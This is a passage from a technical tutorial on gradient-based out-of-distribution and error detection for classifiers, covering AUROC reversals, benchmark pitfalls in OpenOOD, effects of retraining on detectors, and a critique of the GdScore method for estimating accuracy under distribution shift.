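An AUROC far below 50% on validation data usually means that the score ranks inputs in reverse order. This can happen after switching from a uniform target to the predicted class without reversing the rule for flagging. Changing the model can also reverse the order, as it did for the language model Phi-4. Flipping the score's sign turns an AUROC of 20% into 80%, but the decision to flip it must be based on validation data. Flipping the sign can't help when the AUROC is close to 50%. In that case, for a last-layer score, measuring the two factors separately will show whether they conflict.

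A detector can miss confident errors even when its overall AUROC is high. Computing the gradient score's AUROC within each of several narrow confidence ranges, such as 95% to 99%, shows how well the score separates wrong predictions from right ones of similar confidence. If the AUROC is close to 50% in every range, the score detects errors only because it tracks confidence.

A detector fitted to one kind of outlier does much better on OOD data like its training examples than on other OOD data. This happened in OpenOOD with Outlier Exposure, which trains the classifier to be uncertain about a set of outlier images. On CIFAR-100, its AUROC for near OOD images was 88.3%, 7 points above the best method trained without outliers, because its training outliers resembled the near OOD images from TinyImageNet. For far OOD images, its AUROC was 81.4%, lower than that of several methods trained without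 outliers. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that in the benchmark's first version, the training outliers shared classes with the test outliers, which made the task ordinary supervised classification.

Retraining the classifier can make a detector much worse even if the classifier becomes more accurate. Krumpl and colleagues compared the original ResNet-50 (76.2% accurate) with a version trained with a newer recipe (80.9% accurate). Averaged over all detectors and OOD sets, the AUROC fell from 89.1% to 74.3%. On photographs of plants and animals, the FPR95 of ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, rose from 16.8% to 88.6%.

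The supplement to *One Model, Many Behaviors* suggests why. The newer recipe made the average feature vector only about a third as long. Shorter vectors tend to lower GradNorm scores, and GradNorm flags low scores, so a threshold carried over from the old network would probably flag most ordinary inputs. The obvious sign is a sudden jump in the share of flagged inputs right after an update. A new threshold fixes the false alarms but not a worse ranking of inputs, so the comparison with confidence also has to be rerun.

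The best detector may also change with the network. Across the 56 networks, the choice of detector alone explained 7% of the variation in AUROC, while the interaction between detector and network explained 21%. Similarly, OpenOOD found that ASH and ReAct were the two best methods on ResNet-50 but did much worse on vision transformers.

Batch-dependent layers are the easiest problem to detect. An input should get the same score, except for rounding, whether it is scored alone or in either of two batches containing different other inputs. If the scores differ by more than that, the network may still be in training mode, or the code may be averaging the loss over the batch.

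### Estimating accuracy for a whole dataset

Gradient norms have a related use when a classifier meets a whole dataset of new images without labels, such as photographs from a different hospital. The question is then how accurate the classifier is on the dataset, rather than which of its predictions are wrong. Xie, Odonnat and colleagues (2024), in *Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift*, propose a score called GdScore:

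1. Run all $m$ inputs through the classifier.
2. If the confidence for an input is above a threshold, use the predicted class as its label. Otherwise, pick a label at random from all the classes.
3. Average the last-layer gradients over the dataset, which gives

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} (p_i - t_i)\,h_i^\top .$$

4. Take the norm of this average. A large norm suggests low accuracy.

Unlike a detector for single inputs, this method averages the gradients. It requires neither the training data nor a backward pass through the earlier layers. Xie and colleagues report a strong linear relationship between the norm and the true accuracy, and better results than eight other methods on 11 benchmarks. Converting the norm into an accuracy percentage requires fitting the line on some datasets with known accuracy.

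The theory behind the score is weaker than these results. Xie and colleagues motivate it with a linear regression in which the model has slope $c$, the original data has slope $\theta_s$ and the new data has slope $\theta_t$. With labels generated from the original slope, the gradient is proportional to

$$c - \theta_s = (c - \theta_t) + (\theta_t - \theta_s) .$$

They interpret the two terms on the right as the model's distance from the best slope for the new data and the difference between the two datasets. But $\theta_t$ cancels, so a model that has learned the original slope exactly has a gradient of zero, however different the new data is.

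They also prove that the difference in loss between two linear classifiers is at most the larger of their gradient norms times the distance between them. This theorem uses the gradient for the true labels, which the method doesn't have. It also bounds only the difference in loss, so a classifier with a small gradient can still have a high loss. For example, if the true labels are coin flips, a classifier that always predicts 50% has an average gradient of zero but is right only half the time.

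The random labels can make the score fall as predictions become less certain. For example, in a classifier with two classes and a confidence threshold of 80%, an input with 95% confidence has an error signal of −0.05 at its predicted class. An input with 70% confidence gets a random label, so its error signal at its predicted class is +0.20 on average. If both kinds of input have the same features and 20% of the inputs have 70% confidence, the two contributions cancel and the score is close to zero. A dataset of only confident inputs would have a higher score, although it is probably easier. This may rarely happen in real datasets, since confident and uncertain inputs usually have different features.

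Xie and colleagues state that their approach assumes mistakes occur mostly at low confidence. If the new images cause confident mistakes, the method uses the wrong predictions as labels, the gradients stay small and the dataset looks easier than it is. The score also depends heavily on the share of inputs below the confidence threshold. Comparing the score with that share alone, on the same datasets, would show whether the gradient improves the estimate.
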